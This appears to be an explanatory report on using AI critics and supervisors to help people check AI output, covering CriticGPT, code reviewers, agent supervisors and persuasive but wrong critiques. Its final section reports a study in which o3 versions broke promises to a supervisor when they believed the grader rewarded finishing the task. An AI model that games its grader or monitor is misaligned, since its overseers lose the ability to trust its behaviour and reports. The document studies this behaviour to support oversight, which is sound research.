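In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to write critiques pointing out flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. When the summaries had been written by other people to mislead, those with critiques found the intended flaw 50 percent more often.

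The researchers also compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models, so a model may detect problems that it doesn't describe. A flag without an explanation might therefore catch some errors that a written objection misses, though a reviewer would find it harder to check.

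*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors put subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and rated critiques of the code without knowing who had written them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

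CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. Critics that invented more bugs generally caught more real ones too, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed or edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60 percent of the time.

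In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24 percent of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated 6 percent of "flawless" answers that poorly. CriticGPT probably found real problems, but some of the difference may come from the critiques persuading contractors.

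Its successor at OpenAI is a code reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. It can read a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only short pieces. The team accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

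P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right. A bank could set a minimum precision for its flags in the same way.

The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex tool wrote entirely by itself. Programmers changed the code after 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written by people. These figures measure how often programmers accepted a comment, not how often it was right. Still, they suggest that a critic can be useful even when, as here, it is the same underlying model as the one it checks.

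Other recent critics check scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the results give recall but not precision.

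### Supervising agents as they work

Checking finished work is easier than stopping a mistake in progress. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five language models as supervisors of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each action that couldn't be undone, the supervisor saw the work so far and could replace the action with another. It could make only one replacement per run, and it wasn't told whether the run would fail.

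To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment the supervisor stepped in, then let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention. They subtracted five points for every intervention to account for interrupting the work. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

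| Supervisor | Net damage prevented, all runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 points | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but its action raised the success rate by less than half. The supervisors were much better at recognising that something was wrong than at choosing the right correction. This is a reason to have a reviewer choose the correction, although the study had no reviewers.

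The false alarms did little harm in the simulation, but they would matter more where failures are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 runs are heading for failure. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would flag about 48 of them along with 76 successful runs, so about 39 percent of its flags would be right. Only about 14 percent of GPT-6 Luna's flags would be right. These are rough estimates because the study included only 25 successful runs.

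GPT-6.1 Sol's results show why a company shouldn't choose a critic by how well it explains past failures. The model's corrections raised the success rate by 30.6 points in live runs, but by 45.2 points when Canale and Soulis showed it the same 62 runs afterwards and told it the runs had failed. In live runs it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake later. For the other three models that took both tests, there was no clear difference between the live and after-the-fact results.

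DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, and no other supervisor did significantly better. It had been the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was mostly correcting its own mistakes. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote far more reasoning at each check than the other supervisors, which may be why they did well. Apparently, a model that reasons at length in a separate check can catch mistakes it makes while working.

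The study is only indirect evidence for using an opaque model as a critic. The agents were also opaque language models, and the supervisor's action took effect without anyone reviewing it. All the runs used one simulated business, and the agents made honest mistakes instead of trying to evade the supervisor.

### When a critic is persuasive but wrong

A loan officer who gets only a risk estimate of 4 percent has to look in the file for reasons to support the flag. A language model gives its own reasons, which can convince a competent reviewer even if they are wrong. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found AI reviewers criticising figures in papers without having seen the figures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics that rejected correct programs after working through the code incorrectly, so their objections came with what looked like proof.

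Experts can't always tell whether an AI's critique is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One commented, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The critique may well have been right, but finding it reasonable doesn't test whether it was.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured the effect of AI help on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, where people most needed to correct it, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The help didn't make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but it did little to improve their accuracy.

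Training can make a critic more persuasive without making it more accurate. If raters can't verify an obscure objection, they may reward it just for sounding right, and the critic learns to write more like it. McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs partly because raters who know about a bug can see whether the critique found it.

The best remedy is to give the reviewer evidence with every flag that can be checked without trusting the critic. This could be a test that fails when the reviewer runs it, or the company policy clause that a refund breaks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ways of helping people check facts in AI output. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A reviewer's screen should therefore show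 the policy clause and leave out the critic's conclusion.

Evidence can also mislead if the critic quotes a rule but leaves out its exception. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that a detailed critique can shape people's judgement through the issues it selects. Four people who rated a paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, and they might have agreed because the critique was right. Even so, reviewers should have the whole file, not just the critic's extract.

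### When the deployed model learns to please the critic

Suppose an online shop trains its refund agent to get fewer flags from the critic. The shop wants fewer wrong refunds, but the training rewards anything that reduces flags, including mistakes the critic doesn't notice. Højmark and colleagues studied a closely related problem they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

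Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader then behaves like one that follows the developers. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might treat them as false or as part of a test.

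Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. With an earlier version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24 percent of the time. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the belief about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

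These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The grader in the experiment also differed from a critic that sends its flags to a person. But the researchers count a system that monitors a model in use as a grader. A model that has learned to work out what its graders reward might also work out what a critic flags, even if it is never trained on those flags.

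A bank that revises its scorecard until the critic stops flagging its decisions also copies the critic's mistakes, but people can read every line the bank adds. When the critic flags fewer of a language model's outputs, nobody can tell from the model's weights whether it is making fewer errors.

A company should therefore not train the deployed model on the critic's flags. Trębacz and colleagues keep the code reviewer that programmers use separate from the automated checks that score Codex during training, mainly because false alarms are acceptable in a training check but not in a tool for programmers. They also compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in code written by people, to check whether Codex is learning to get around the reviewer. So far the reviewer has remained about as effective on both, though they acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure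 this directly.

Training only on flags that reviewers have confirmed would avoid teaching the model the critic's false alarms. But it would mostly remove errors the critic can find, so an unflagged case would become weaker evidence that the work is correct. It would be safer to train on a random sample of all the agent's work, checked by people who don't see the flags, though this takes much more effort. If 5 percent of runs fail, people have to check about 20 to find one failure, compared with two or three of the runs that Gemini 3.8 Flash would flag in the example above.
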